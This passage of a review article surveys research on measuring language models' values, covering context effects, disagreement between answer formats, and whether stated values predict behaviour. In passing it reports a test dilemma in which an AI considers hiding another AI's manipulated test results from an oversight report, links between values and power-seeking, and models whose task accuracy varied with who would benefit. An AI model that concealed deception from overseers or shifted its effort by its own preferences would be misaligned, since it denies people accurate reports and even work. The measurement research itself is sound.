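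The second experiment repeated part of *Utility Engineering*. The models chose between pairs of outcomes, drawn from 50 in six areas, including human lives, money, animals and the model's own continued operation. Each pair appeared 20 times in each context, ten times in each order. The researchers then fitted Thurstone's model to the choices.

The broad order of the 50 outcomes was very stable, with an average rank correlation of .96 between pairs of contexts. Saving lives consistently ranked above receiving money, which ranked above debt. But 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two contexts. Outcomes about animals and human lives moved by about three places on average, while world events such as nuclear war moved by 1.4.

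A high correlation across a very mixed list can hide these changes. If a list runs from nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, most of its order is obvious, and reshuffling seven similar outcomes in the middle hardly affects the correlation. The Qwen model's rankings of the outcomes about human lives correlated at only .42 between the two most different contexts. A value survey is closer to ranking similar outcomes, because most of Schwartz's values are things that many people approve of.

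Some of the reversals concern questions that matter for safety. In the school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing a single death for six of the seven world regions where the death could occur. It did so for two regions in the video script and for none in the other three contexts.

The exchange rates between outcomes were less stable across contexts than the order of the outcomes. To calculate the rates, Trhlik and colleagues set the utility of "no change" to zero in every context and divided one outcome's utility by another's. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest ratio across the five contexts was 2.47 times the smallest, averaged over the models. It was 1.69 times the smallest for Llama-3.1-8B and 3.68 times for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

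This ratio of utilities is a simpler measure than the number of lives in one country that equals one life in another. Comparing the largest and smallest of five estimates also exaggerates the typical change, since random error alone would make them differ. For the median pair, the average change between two contexts was a factor of 1.55, which is still too large to treat a single exchange rate as a property of the model.

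### Are these shifts errors?

If a model ranks security above benevolence when the options are labelled A and B, but below it when they are labelled 1 and 2, the difference is an error, because the labels have nothing to do with either value. The right response is to average over several sets of labels. The same applies to differences caused by spelling mistakes or the direction of the scale.

A change of task is different because it can give the model a reason to change its answer. A school essay and a video script have different audiences and conventions, so the best choice for one may not suit the other. People also describe their priorities differently in a job interview than among friends, and we don't usually conclude that they have no values.

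The variance formula assumes that all the prompts measure the same thing. *Hidden Measurement Error* explicitly requires the task and answer format to stay the same across prompts. A set of prompts that mixes school essays and video scripts doesn't meet this condition. Suppose a model's security score is 4.2 in news articles and 3.4 in video scripts. The average of 3.8 matches neither task's score, and more samples would only confirm the difference. The researcher should average over wordings within each task and report a separate profile for each.

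It is harder to say whether the model's preferences really change between tasks. Trhlik and colleagues note that their experiment can't distinguish a change in the model's preferences from a change in what it thinks the user wants. One of their results fits the second explanation. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 reasoned for a Reddit post, it ranked outcomes involving debt higher than it did elsewhere. It seems unlikely that the model valued debt more in that context, and it may have picked the option that would make a better post.

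The distinction matters for any claim about what the model itself values, but it may not matter much to someone who plans to use the model to write news articles, because the choices made in that task are the ones readers will see. Researchers could investigate by keeping the task fixed and changing only what the prompt reveals about the user's opinions. If the answers changed as much as they do between tasks, the model's inferences about the user could plausibly explain the task effect too.

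## Do ratings, forced choices and free text agree?

A researcher can also keep the subject of a question fixed and change only the answer format, from a rating to a forced choice or free text. If all three formats measure the same priorities, they should produce similar profiles. Survey researchers call this agreement convergent validity.

Two formats can disagree badly even on a simple question. *Validity Without Ground Truth* (Alexander and Kling, 2026) gave six models a published survey about what households would pay for cleaner water. Claude Haiku 4.5, advising a household with an income of $75,000, recommended a yes vote in every draw, even at a tax of $3,000 a year. But when asked for the highest acceptable tax for a richer household, earning $100,000, it gave median answers from $575 to $1,650. The vote question always listed "No" before "Yes", so a tendency to say yes or to pick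 the second option could explain the votes.

### The same situations in three formats

Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) report the most direct test for values in *STONIC*. They took 5,144 situations from four existing collections covering social problems, everyday decisions, moral choices and the deployment of AI. Each situation comes with two written responses, or five in the smallest collection. They tested 35 configurations of open models, each a model with fixed settings and a fixed prompt format. Of these, 20 used models trained as assistants and 15 used base models.

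Each model first rated every response separately, using six phrases from "not like me at all" to "very much like me". It then saw the responses in pairs, with each pair in both orders, and chose one each time. Finally, it saw the situation without any responses and wrote what should be done and why. Each model answered each prompt once, at temperature 0.

In one situation about a divorce, GLM-4.7 Flash gave its highest rating to a response about personal growth and building a support network. When it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. When it answered in free text, it recommended consulting a divorce attorney and making a plan. A researcher could infer a different value from each answer.

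### Ratings usually predict choices

To compare ratings with choices, Chetvergov and colleagues scored each pair of responses 1 if the model chose the one it had rated higher, 0 if it chose the other, and 0.5 if the ratings were tied. They averaged the scores within each collection and then across the four collections, so that the largest, with 3,000 situations, did not outweigh the smallest, with 104. Choosing at random would give an average of 0.5. Of the 17 configurations with usable data, the ten that passed all the study's tests had a median score of 0.73.

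Ties pull this score towards 0.5. If a share $t$ of the pairs are tied and the model chooses the higher-rated response in a share $h$ of the rest, the score is

$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}t + (1-t)h$$

If 30% of the pairs were tied, a score of 0.73 would mean that the model chose the higher-rated response 83% of the time when its ratings differed.

The count of ten out of 17 understates how well ratings and choices agreed. To pass, a configuration needed valid answers for at least 80% of the material, and at least 80 situations, in every collection. Its overall result also had to be statistically significant after correction for multiple tests, positive in at least three collections, and still positive when any one collection was left out. All 17 configurations had significant results that were positive in every collection, so the other seven must have failed because too many answers were missing.

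The remaining 18 configurations, 14 of them base models, gave too few valid answers to calculate a score. Ministral 3 14B, an assistant model, rated every response but never made a choice in the required format. We don't know whether its choices would have matched its ratings, and counting the missing answers as disagreement would have confused its values with its ability to follow a format.

Option order affected the choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it, but the effect was small in most of them. Ten favoured option A and eight favoured option B, and the share of A answers ranged from 39% to 66%.

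### Profiles from free text agree less

Chetvergov and colleagues also turned the answers in each format into a profile of Schwartz's ten values. A program, called a scorer here, estimated how far each written response and each free answer supports or opposes each value. For each model, they then correlated the rankings of the ten values between formats.

| Formats compared | Median rank correlation | Range across models |
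|---|---|---|
| Ratings and choices | .73 | −.38 to .95 |
| Ratings and free text | .43 | −.48 to .66 |
| Choices and free text | .50 | .13 to .70 |

With only ten values, the correlation between two random rankings has a standard deviation of .33, so the medians are more informative than the result for any one model.

The .73 also depends partly on how the researchers built the profiles. Suppose a situation has two responses with value scores $v_1$ and $v_2$ and ratings $r_1$ and $r_2$. After centring the ratings, the situation adds this to the rating profile:

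$$\tfrac{1}{2}(r_1 - r_2)(v_1 - v_2)$$

The choice profile gets $v_1 - v_2$ if the model picks the first response and $v_2 - v_1$ if it picks the second. So whenever the model chooses the response it rated higher, the situation moves both profiles in the same direction, even if the scorer scores the responses' values wrongly. Free answers are new texts, and the scorer's errors on them don't cancel out in this way. Some of the drop from .73 to .43 may therefore come from these errors.

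The table below shows how the average rank of some values changed between formats, including the PVQ-40, which the models also answered. Each column averages over a different number of models.

| Value | PVQ-40 | Ratings | Choices | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-direction | 1 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| Universalism | 2 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Benevolence | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Security | 5 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Achievement | 7 | 10 | 9 | 4 |
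| Conformity | 9 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Power | 10 | 8 | 10 | 10 |

Power always ranked near the bottom, but conformity was ninth on the questionnaire and first in the ratings. The median correlation between the questionnaire and free text was only .04. Part of this gap reflects what the questions were about, because the questionnaire describes people in general terms, while the situations often involve rules and duties. The ranking also changed between collections, with security first in free answers about AI deployment and conformity first in answers about everyday decisions.

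### Scorers disagree about the same text

Universalism's ninth place in free text shows how much the ranking depends on the scorer. The main scorer extracts the statements that express a value and passes them to a model called ValueLlama, which labels the value each one supports or opposes. With this scorer, universalism appeared in only 4.5% of the answers. When the researchers gave the same statements to another classifier, based on a model called DeBERTa, universalism came first. The median correlation between each surveyed model's two profiles was .39, lower than the correlation between ratings and free text.

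The two programs measure slightly different things. The second detects only whether a text mentions a value, so it counts an answer that argues against power as evidence of power. That can't explain all of the disagreement, because ValueLlama gave 47% of the free answers a score of zero on every value, including some that mentioned responsibility for the environment.

To check the scorers, three people labelled the values in 200 of the free answers, though they agreed with one another only moderately. ValueLlama gave a higher score to a value that most of them had marked as present than to one that most had marked as absent 59% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The DeBERTa classifier did so 78% of the time. A third scorer, FULCRA, reached 89%, but only on the 91 answers for which its scores were available. The correlations of .43 and .50 were calculated with ValueLlama's scores,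 which matched people's labels least well.

The main scorer assigned no value to so many answers that no configuration had enough scored text in all four collections to meet the coverage rules for these comparisons. The researchers therefore report the correlations but don't claim that any model expresses the same values in free text as in its ratings or choices.

A stronger general model may be a better scorer. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts* (2026), GPT-4o scored ten models' replies to the PVQ-40, and its scores correlated with the models' own ratings at .874 on average. It also agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with each other. But judging a reply about one known portrait is probably easier than finding all the values in an open answer.

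### Models prefer their own earlier answers

Chetvergov and colleagues then had each model choose between its own free answer and each of the written responses, again in both orders. They scored a comparison +1 if the model chose its own answer both times, −1 if it chose the written response both times, and 0 if it switched. All 17 configurations with enough data favoured their own answers. The median score was .79. A model with that score chose its own answer in both orders in 79% to 90% of the comparisons.

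This is the largest effect in the study, but it isn't clear that values caused it. The models were asked to explain what should be done and why, while many of the written responses only describe an action. A model might prefer any answer that gives reasons, or any text in a style like its own. Comparing its answer with a free answer from another model would help separate these explanations.

### Allowing neutral answers

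Forced choices may disagree with other formats because they hide the neutral answers that *Mind the Gap* found so common. In the same study, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues compared how the models ranked 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and care, in two settings. In one, the models said which of two values should take priority in general. In the other, they chose between actions in the 3,000 AI dilemmas that STONIC uses, and each chosen action counted as a win for the values behind it.

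The researchers ranked the values separately for the abstract questions and the dilemmas and then correlated the two rankings. In some versions, the models could also give neutral answers, which the researchers left out of the rankings.

| Neutral answers allowed | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | Varied widely; about .2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| In abstract questions only | Much higher; about .7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
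| In both | Near zero or negative for many models |

Mahajan and colleagues attribute the rise to the removal of weak preferences. A model forced to choose between creativity and adaptability may have no reason to prefer either, so its answer adds noise to the ranking. If the model can answer "it depends", the ranking uses only the pairs where it has a clear preference.

When the dilemmas also allowed neutral answers, many models chose them so often that each value's rank depended on a small number of wins and losses. Some Mistral models gave a neutral answer to nearly every dilemma.

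### Could dropping answers produce this pattern?

Dropping answers at random would make a ranking noisier and usually lower its correlation with another one, so having fewer answers probably doesn't explain the rise from .2 to .7 on its own. The rise more likely depends on which answers were dropped, or on something else that changed between the versions.

The wording may have been one such change, since the forced version reproduced an earlier study's protocol. Another complication is that the win rates depend on which pairs remain. A useful control would keep only the forced answers for pairs on which the model was decisive when it could be neutral. If the correlation rose to .7, selection alone would explain the increase. Dropping the same number of forced answers at random would give a baseline, but the paper doesn't report one.

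A calculation makes the fall in the last row easier to test. Suppose each dilemma sets one value against another, so each of the 16 values appears in 375 dilemmas. Suppose also that the values' true win rates have a standard deviation of 0.10 and the correlation is .70 when the model answers every dilemma. If neutral answers were spread at random, we would expect roughly the following.

| Neutral answers in the dilemmas | Dilemmas left per value | Expected correlation |
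|---|---|---|
| 0% | 375 | .70 |
| 70% | 113 | .65 |
| 95% | 19 | .47 |
| 99% | 4 | .26 |

Losing data at random would therefore weaken the correlation substantially only if nearly all the answers were neutral, and on average it wouldn't make the correlation negative. The numbers are invented, but they suggest that lost data isn't the whole explanation.

Selection could explain the rest. Suppose a model chooses truthfulness over care in 70 of 100 dilemmas when forced to choose. If it can stay neutral, it might answer "it depends" in 90 of them and choose only in the ten most extreme, where telling the truth would lead to someone's death. Care might win eight of those ten. Truthfulness would then rank below care, even though it won most of the forced choices, and enough reversals like this could make the correlation negative.

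So dropping neutral answers could produce the fall, and it could contribute to the rise if the forced answers on those pairs were arbitrary. The .7 measures how well the two rankings agree when the abstract one uses only the model's clear answers, so it doesn't show that the model has a stable order for all 16 values. The neutral options were always C and D, so a preference for those letters or positions could also have changed how many answers were dropped.

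Models also take neutral positions when nobody offers them a neutral option. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) examined six models' writing about 107 political issues in the Swedish election. On 77 of those issues, most of the GPT model's texts were neutral or ambivalent. *Effects of Answer Format Variation on Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) found that Mistral 7B had the highest bias score with closed questions and the lowest with open ones. Much of the drop came from the model declining to decide, so the lower score doesn't show that it was less biased.

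### Political questionnaires and open answers

Concerns about forced answers go back to early studies of models' politics, many of which used the Political Compass Test. The test has 62 statements and four possible answers, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) found that 10 of 12 earlier studies had used prompts meant to force the model to pick one of these answers.

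They gave the statements to ten models without forcing an answer. Zephyr, a small open model, and three of the four GPT models never picked an option, and even the most compliant model didn't pick one about a quarter of the time. In a sample of 100 such replies, 95% emphasised that the model could not express an opinion, and 63% gave arguments for both sides. The researchers then tried increasingly forceful instructions, including "or I will lose my job". These worked on GPT-3.5 and had almost no effect on GPT-4, while the Llama 2 models answered less often than they did with a plain instruction.

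For the open format, Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and a Mistral model to take a clear stance on each statement in a text such as a blog post or opinion piece. Another model classified each text as agreeing or disagreeing with the statement, and its labels matched those of human readers almost perfectly. GPT-3.5 switched from mostly agreeing in multiple choice to mostly disagreeing in open text on 19 of the 62 statements, and Mistral did so on 23. Neither model switched from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement.

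The researchers describe the result as a shift towards right-leaning and libertarian answers. But the changes all go from agreement to disagreement, which could also come from a tendency to agree in multiple choice, or to disagree when writing an opinion piece. The apparent political shift would then depend on the wording of the test's statements. Repeating the experiment with each statement reversed would show which explanation is right.

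These models are old, but newer models' answers also depend on the type of question. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (Barmettler, 2026) compared models' answers to a Swiss election questionnaire with their votes on 48 real referendums. Eight leading models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, generally agreed most with left-wing parties on the questionnaire and with centrist parties on the referendums. A model's position on the questionnaire did not predict the direction of its votes, although eight models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship. Part of the difference may come from replacing the questionnaire's four-point scale with a yes-or-no vote. Grok 4.20 voted no on 45 of the 48 proposals, whether they were progressive or conservative, which could reflect caution about change or just a tendency to say no.

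In *Generative Value Conflicts Reveal LLM Priorities*, Liu, Ghate and colleagues (2026) used a program called ConflictScope to write scenarios in which two values from a given list conflict. They tested models with multiple-choice questions and with messages from a simulated user, to which the models replied freely. In their free replies, the models gave less priority to protective values, such as avoiding harm, and more to personal values, such as the user's autonomy, than in their multiple-choice answers.

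This change may occur because the simulated user wants help. Suppose someone asks for a plan to fast for a week. In a multiple-choice question, a model might say that an assistant should put the person's safety first. When the person asks directly, it might provide the plan with a few warnings. Both values are still involved, but the model now has to respond to the request rather than judge how an assistant should respond.

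### What disagreement between formats can mean

If two formats measure different constructs, each can give consistent results that don't match the other's. The shift that ConflictScope found seems to be an example, because it has a clear direction and a plausible cause. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) gives another possible example. Direct statements and short scenarios meant to measure the same traits had an average correlation of −.07 across models. The readout method didn't cause this mismatch, because direct answers read from repeated samples and from token probabilities had a correlation of .999.

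A noisy format can make two measurements disagree even when the model's priorities are the same in both. If $\rho_x$ and $\rho_y$ are the reliabilities of the two formats, the correlation we observe is approximately

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{\rho_x \rho_y}$$

In STONIC, the main text scorer's profiles had median correlations of .39 with the DeBERTa classifier's and .71 with FULCRA's. If we use these figures to estimate the reliability of the text profiles, and assume that the ratings have no error, the observed correlation of .43 between ratings and free text would correspond to a true correlation of .5 to .7. This estimate is rough because the scorers don't measure exactly the same thing, but noise could account for a large part of the gap between ratings and free text.

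The model may also have no settled preference that either format could measure. Its answers would then change with small details of the question, and it might choose a neutral option whenever one was available. But a model that never answers neutrally may still have no settled preference. *Preference Reasoning under Indeterminacy in Large Language Models* (2026) gave models a set of preferences that left some comparisons undetermined. On one type of question, two models almost never recognised this, and gave a definite answer instead.

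Researchers can partly separate these explanations by first repeating each format with new samples and wordings. If a format's results change across repeats, a difference between them and another format's results is little evidence about values. If both formats give stable results that differ in a consistent direction, they probably measure different things. If a model's answers vary within every format, especially on pairs it rates as equal, it probably has no firm order for those values.

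Formats sometimes agree. In *It's the humans, not the data* (2026), a study of bias between countries, seven models chose an option either immediately or after one or two sentences of reasoning, and six favoured the same side in both conditions. In *Emotional Labor Strategy Preferences in LLM Personas*, Saim and Jiang (2026) had GPT-5.4 play 50 fictional characters who either chose one of three ways to handle their emotions or rated all three. The correlation between conscientiousness and trying to change the feeling itself was almost the same in both formats (.60 and .63). But these characters were selected to have very different personalities, which makes a pattern across respondents easier to find than the order of ten values within one model.

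## Do measured values predict what a model does?

A survey that ranks honesty as a model's top value helps predict its behaviour only if the model also acts honestly outside the survey. Researchers have compared survey results with several kinds of behaviour, but some of the tests they used hardly differ from another survey. The table lists the tests furthest from ordinary use first.

| Test | What the researcher records | Why it may differ from ordinary use |
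|---|---|---|
| Written dilemma | Which of two described actions the model picks | Nothing happens as a result of the choice |
| Prepared reply | How probable the model finds a reply that someone else wrote | The model might never write that reply |
| Reply to a user | What the model writes when someone asks for help | A script or another model usually plays the user |
| Task or action with tools | What the model gets done, or how long it keeps trying | The model may recognise the test |

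Questionnaires predict behaviour only moderately well even in people. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) notes that broad personality traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour at more than about .20. A stated intention to perform that behaviour correlates with it at about .47. We should compare the correlations for language models with these figures rather than with a perfect correlation of 1.

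### Choices in written dilemmas

*Will AI Tell Lies to Save Sick Children?* (Chiu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents LitmusValues, a method that infers a model's priorities from its choices in dilemmas. The researchers took 16 values, such as privacy, truthfulness and care, from principles that Anthropic and OpenAI have published for their models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the dilemmas, and the researchers used 3,000 of them. In one, an AI system discovers that another AI has manipulated its test results, but shutting that AI down would halt promising trials for terminally ill patients. The model has to decide whether to hide the deception in its oversight report.

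Claude 3.5 Sonnet also labelled the values behind each action. People checked the labels for 150 dilemmas and gave them an average score of 4.25 out of 5 for how well the values supported the actions. Each time a model chooses an action, it counts as a win for the values behind that action over the values behind the other one. Elo ratings calculated from these wins give a ranking of the values.

The rankings from the models' choices did not match their answers when researchers asked them directly which value matters more. The rank correlation was −.12 for GPT-4o and −.32 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both models ranked privacy 14th of 16 in their direct answers and first in their choices. With 16 values, the correlation between two random rankings has a standard deviation of .26, so negative correlations of this size could easily arise by chance. Mahajan and colleagues later showed that the correlation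 also depends heavily on whether the model can give a neutral answer.

More importantly, Chiu and colleagues tested whether the dilemma rankings predict anything outside the dilemmas. They compared the rankings with scores on HarmBench, which measures whether a model resists requests for help with harms such as cybercrime and biological weapons. Across 28 models, putting more weight on privacy (.51), truthfulness (.43) and respect (.40) correlated with safer scores, while putting more weight on care (−.48), learning (−.49) and sustainability (−.55) correlated with less safe ones.

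This is evidence of prediction, because HarmBench involves different situations and measures what the models produce. But only these six of the 16 values tested were significant. If we correct for testing 16 values, only sustainability remains significant, and only narrowly. The 28 models also include several sizes of the same model, so they are not independent cases. A developer that trains hard for safety might raise both a model's concern for privacy and its HarmBench score, without one causing the other. Comparing models from the same developer would help separate these explanations.

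Chiu and colleagues also calculated how often risky behaviour occurs alongside each value in the dilemmas. Actions expressing truthfulness were 78% less likely to involve power-seeking, while those expressing creativity were almost three times as likely to. These figures are weaker evidence because Claude 3.5 Sonnet assigned both the value labels and the risk labels. A model that labels an action "truthful" will rarely also label it "deception", so some of these associations follow from the meaning of the words.

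Hua Shen and colleagues (2025) studied a similar mismatch, often called the value-action gap, by comparing models' stated values with their choices of actions that express those values. Song and colleagues object that in tests of this kind, often nobody has independently checked that the actions express the intended values, and that the tasks still resemble questionnaires.

### How probable a model finds prepared replies

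To avoid both problems, Song and colleagues used Value Portrait, a dataset that several of them had helped build. It contains 104 real questions from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby, each with five possible replies. In the study behind the dataset, 681 people filled in short questionnaires on values and personality, and rated how similar the replies were to their own thinking. A reply counts as expressing security, for example, if people's ratings of it correlated with their security scores at .30 or more. The link between a reply and a value therefore comes from human answers rather than a researcher's or a model's opinion of the text.

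Song and colleagues gave each question to eight open models from the Gemma 3, Qwen 2.5, Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS families, and calculated how probable each model found each prepared reply. For each question $q$ with replies that express a value $v$, let $\ell_{v,q}$ be the average log-probability the model gives those replies. If there are $n_v$ such questions, the model's score for the value is

$$L_v = \frac{1}{n_v}\sum_{q}\ell_{v,q}$$

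Averaging within each question first keeps a question with several relevant replies from counting more than a question with one. The researchers then ranked the values by this score and compared the ranking with those from the PVQ-40 and PVQ-21. They did the same for personality with two Big Five questionnaires. The table gives average rank correlations over the eight models.

| Rankings compared | Values | Personality |
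|---|---|---|
| Longer and shorter questionnaire | .74 | .77 |
| Longer questionnaire and replies | .31 | .26 |
| Shorter questionnaire and replies | .28 | .11 |

Scores on the two value questionnaires correlated far more strongly with each other than either did with the replies. The correlation between the PVQ-40 and the replies varied widely between models: it was .72 for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model and −.08 for the smaller Qwen 3 model. In people, however, questionnaire scores helped predict which replies a person would identify with, even for people whose data the researchers had not used to link the replies to values. So, in people, the questionnaires and the replies measure something in common.

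### Disguised questions and personas

Song and colleagues suspected that the questionnaires agree because models can tell what the questions are about. They showed seven models one item at a time, along with the definition of a value or trait, and asked whether the item measured that value or trait. They scored the answers from 0 to 1, with deductions for both missed and false matches. The models averaged .69 to .83 on the questionnaires but only .09 on the Value Portrait replies.

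The researchers then disguised all 84 items of the two longer questionnaires by rewording them. "Is talkative", for instance, became "keeps a conversation going long after others have run out of things to say". On the personality questionnaire, the share of variation in answers explained by the trait an item measures fell from 49% to 24%, and it fell in every model. On the PVQ-40, the corresponding share fell only from 53% to 43%, which was not statistically significant. The rewording did not hide the values very well, since the models' recognition score fell only from .70 to .63. The evidence that recognisable wording creates consistency is therefore strong for personality but only suggestive for values.

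Comparing base models with the assistants built on them supports the same explanation. In four such pairs, assistant training raised the share on the original PVQ-40 from 42% to 61% on average, but the share on the disguised version stayed at about 45%. Training seems to have made these models react to recognisable values.

In another test, Song and colleagues told seven of the models to answer as a member of some group, such as people over 80 or left-wing people. They compared the change in each model's ten value scores with how that group differs from others in the European Social Survey. Their similarity measure is 1 if the changes and the survey differences point in the same direction, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposite. It averaged .60 for the PVQ-40, .47 for the PVQ-21 and −.03 for the replies.

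The average similarity was near zero (−.03) because positive and negative values largely cancelled out. For the replies, similarity was .62 for the female persona and −.59 for the male one, and .65 for the left-wing persona and −.69 for the right-wing one. We would expect this if any persona prompt moved the replies in roughly the same direction, since a shift that resembles how women differ from men is close to the reverse of how men differ from women. The models may have reacted more to having a persona than to which persona it was.

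### Are prepared replies a fair test?

The main objection to these results is that they measure the probability of prepared replies, not what a model writes freely. A model may agree with a reply and still assign it a low probability because it would have worded it differently. To check that the prepared replies were realistic, Song and colleagues drew ten replies from each model for each question and ranked them together with the five prepared ones. The most probable prepared reply typically came fourth out of 15. This suggests that reply was realistic, but it doesn't show that the model would ever write the other four.

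Length is another problem, because a reply's log-probability is the sum over all its tokens. If each token has a probability of .5, a 40-token reply scores −27.7 and a 60-token reply scores −41.6, regardless of what they recommend. Values that appear in short replies will therefore rank higher. In all eight models, power ranked higher in the replies than on the PVQ-40, and hedonism ranked lower. This could reflect the models' priorities or the texts of the replies. When Song and colleagues averaged over tokens instead, some correlations changed, but the questionnaires still agreed with each other significantly better than with the replies.

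The replies are also a noisy measure of values, even when people judge them. When Song and colleagues scored each reply by people's average ratings, the value it expressed explained only 8% of the variation, compared with about 2% by chance. It explained about 4% of the variation in the models' probabilities, which was no better than chance. Noise of this size would lower any correlation with a questionnaire. Song and colleagues place their measure somewhere between a questionnaire and free writing, which seems right. Their results are a good reason not to trust a questionnaire alone, but the figure of .3 may understate how well questionnaires predict what these models would write freely.

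### Advice and refusals

Studies that let models write their own replies have produced the highest correlations. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026), most of them at the UK AI Security Institute, tested five unnamed frontier models in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* Each model compared every pair from a list of 72 entities five times, saying which one "has the most positive impact on the world". The published prompts don't show what kind of entities these were. In separate conversations, a simulated user who had won $1,000 in a lottery asked which of two entities to donate it to.

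The ranking from the first question correlated with the ranking from the donation advice at .94 to .98. When the user instead asked how to divide $100,000 among 36 of the entities, the correlations were .80 to .91. The conversations were separate, so a model could not have copied its earlier answers.

But the two questions are very close in meaning, since anyone who thinks one organisation does more good than another would normally recommend donating to it. The donation advice even matched the pairwise preferences slightly better than the models' direct rankings did (.91 to .92), although those rankings covered only half of the list. The result matters to users because it shows that models give them the same judgement they give researchers, but giving this advice differs little from answering the survey.

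Refusals are a more demanding test because the preference question contains nothing about them. The researchers dropped the parts of the prompt meant to prevent refusals, repeated each donation question up to 100 times, and counted the attempts until the model gave a usable answer. All five models refused more often when the question involved entities they had ranked low, with correlations of .57 to .83. In three of the models, the reasons for refusing also differed. These models described the choice as a personal decision in 96–99% of refusals involving the most preferred entities, but in 51–61% of those involving the least preferred, where they more often claimed that they had to stay neutral.

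The preferences may not have caused the refusals. Developers train models to be careful with controversial subjects, so a controversial organisation might get both a low rating for its impact and more refusals. A fairer test would compare equally controversial entities that the model ranks differently.

*Brief Explorations in LLM Value Rankings*, by Tim Hua and three colleagues, includes a more open-ended test. In follow-up conversations, the higher-ranked value tended to win. The follow-up was small, and the team calls the post an interim note. The rankings also came from replies, not questionnaires, so the test shows that some priorities carry over from one kind of conversation to another.

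Hua and colleagues' negative result on refusals may not contradict Slama and colleagues' finding, because the experiments changed different things. Hua and colleagues rewrote the same borderline request to appeal to values the model ranked highly, while Slama and colleagues changed who would benefit from the answer. A model may react to what a request is about but not to a more attractive description of it.

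### Personality questionnaires and behavioural tasks

*The Personality Illusion* (Han, Kocielnik and colleagues, 2025) reported that models gave coherent answers to personality questionnaires, but that these answers did not predict their choices in behavioural tasks. Kocielnik and colleagues later examined whether the questionnaires were the reason. They compared Big Five items, which describe general traits ("I see myself as someone who is cautious"), with items about the task itself ("When making risky decisions in this card game, I intend to flip cards carefully").

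They tested 11 models on four tasks, which measured risk-taking in a card game, giving in to social pressure, honesty in reporting confidence, and implicit bias. They varied the temperature, the random seed, the system prompt and the version of the questionnaire, and correlated each model's answers with its behaviour across about 54 such conditions. The table gives the average correlations for the task-specific questions.

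| Task | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about confidence | .67 | .53 |
| Giving in to social pressure | .47 | −.07 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 |

In the same conversation, the first three tasks together averaged .40, about as high as in people. The best Big Five traits reached only .06 to .07 on those tasks. On implicit bias, a stronger stated intention to avoid bias went with more stereotyped answers.

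The drop from .47 to −.07 is the most useful result for survey designers. The models stated fairly similar intentions about social pressure whether or not the task followed in the same conversation (.59), but their behaviour in one setting was unrelated to their behaviour in the other (−.02). The questionnaire had apparently influenced the behaviour it was supposed to predict, because asking a model about a policy works partly as an instruction to follow it. Only two of the 11 models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation when the conversations were separate.

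Personas did not restore the link between questionnaire answers and behaviour in any of the other nine models. They usually made the answers more stable between conversations, but the behaviour did not change to match. A developer who gives a chatbot a cautious character could therefore get consistently cautious self-descriptions without more cautious behaviour.

The low correlations are limited evidence because they describe how one model varies between settings, not how models differ from each other. If a model is equally cautious in all 54 conditions, its questionnaire might describe it accurately and still have a correlation near zero, because its caution doesn't vary. Comparing average scores between models would test whether the questionnaires capture such stable differences, though with only 11 models the answer would be imprecise. The study is also about personality and intentions,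 so value questionnaires might not do as badly as the Big Five or as well as the task-specific questions.

### Performance and actions with tools

A model could give preferred organisations more favourable advice and still work equally hard for all of them. To test whether models work harder for entities they prefer, Slama and colleagues gave the five models true-or-false questions from BoolQ, a reading test. The user said that a correct answer would win $1,000 for one of the 72 entities. The table shows how each model's preferences correlated with its behaviour.

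| Model | Donation advice | Refusals of donation advice | Accuracy on the reading test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | .94 | .57 | .15 |
| B | .96 | .76 | .55 |
| C | .98 | .83 | .64 |
| D | .98 | .66 | −.24 |
| E | .98 | .81 | −.10 |

Models B and C were more accurate when the money would go to entities they preferred. Model D tended to be less accurate, and this was clearer on a second set of questions. A correlation measures how consistently accuracy rises with preference, not how much it rises, and even the high correlations here reflect very small differences. Model C's accuracy rose from 88.9% for its least preferred entities to 89.5% for its most preferred, or about 64 more correct answers out of 9,427.

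The researchers then tried tasks in which the models could search the web and run programs. Each model did 53 tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 16 hacking exercises from Cybench, and did every task for both its five most and its five least preferred entities. The researchers found no significant differences between the two groups, but each group had only 1,325 runs on GAIA and 400 on Cybench. If we treat the runs as independent, the standard error of the difference could be up to 1.9 points on GAIA and 3.5 on Cybench. The researchers would probably have missed an effect as small as Model C's 0.6 points, so the result rules out only large effects.

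*Value Leakage* (2026) reports an effect in a similar situation. In a task where models used tools and the outcome led to a donation, how long they kept trying depended on who would receive the money. The two findings are compatible because persistence and success are different measures. A model might give up sooner on attempts that would have failed anyway, which would hardly change its success rate.

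A preference that looks strong in a survey may still not motivate a model. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven models' choices between outcomes that involved religions, animals, countries and policies. These utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fit, slightly more than in *Utility Engineering*. But the preferences did not influence the models' behaviour when they could have served as incentives. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a post that appears to describe the same research, the test was a competition. If the result holds, preferences that accurately predict held-out survey answers may not influence anything else a model does.

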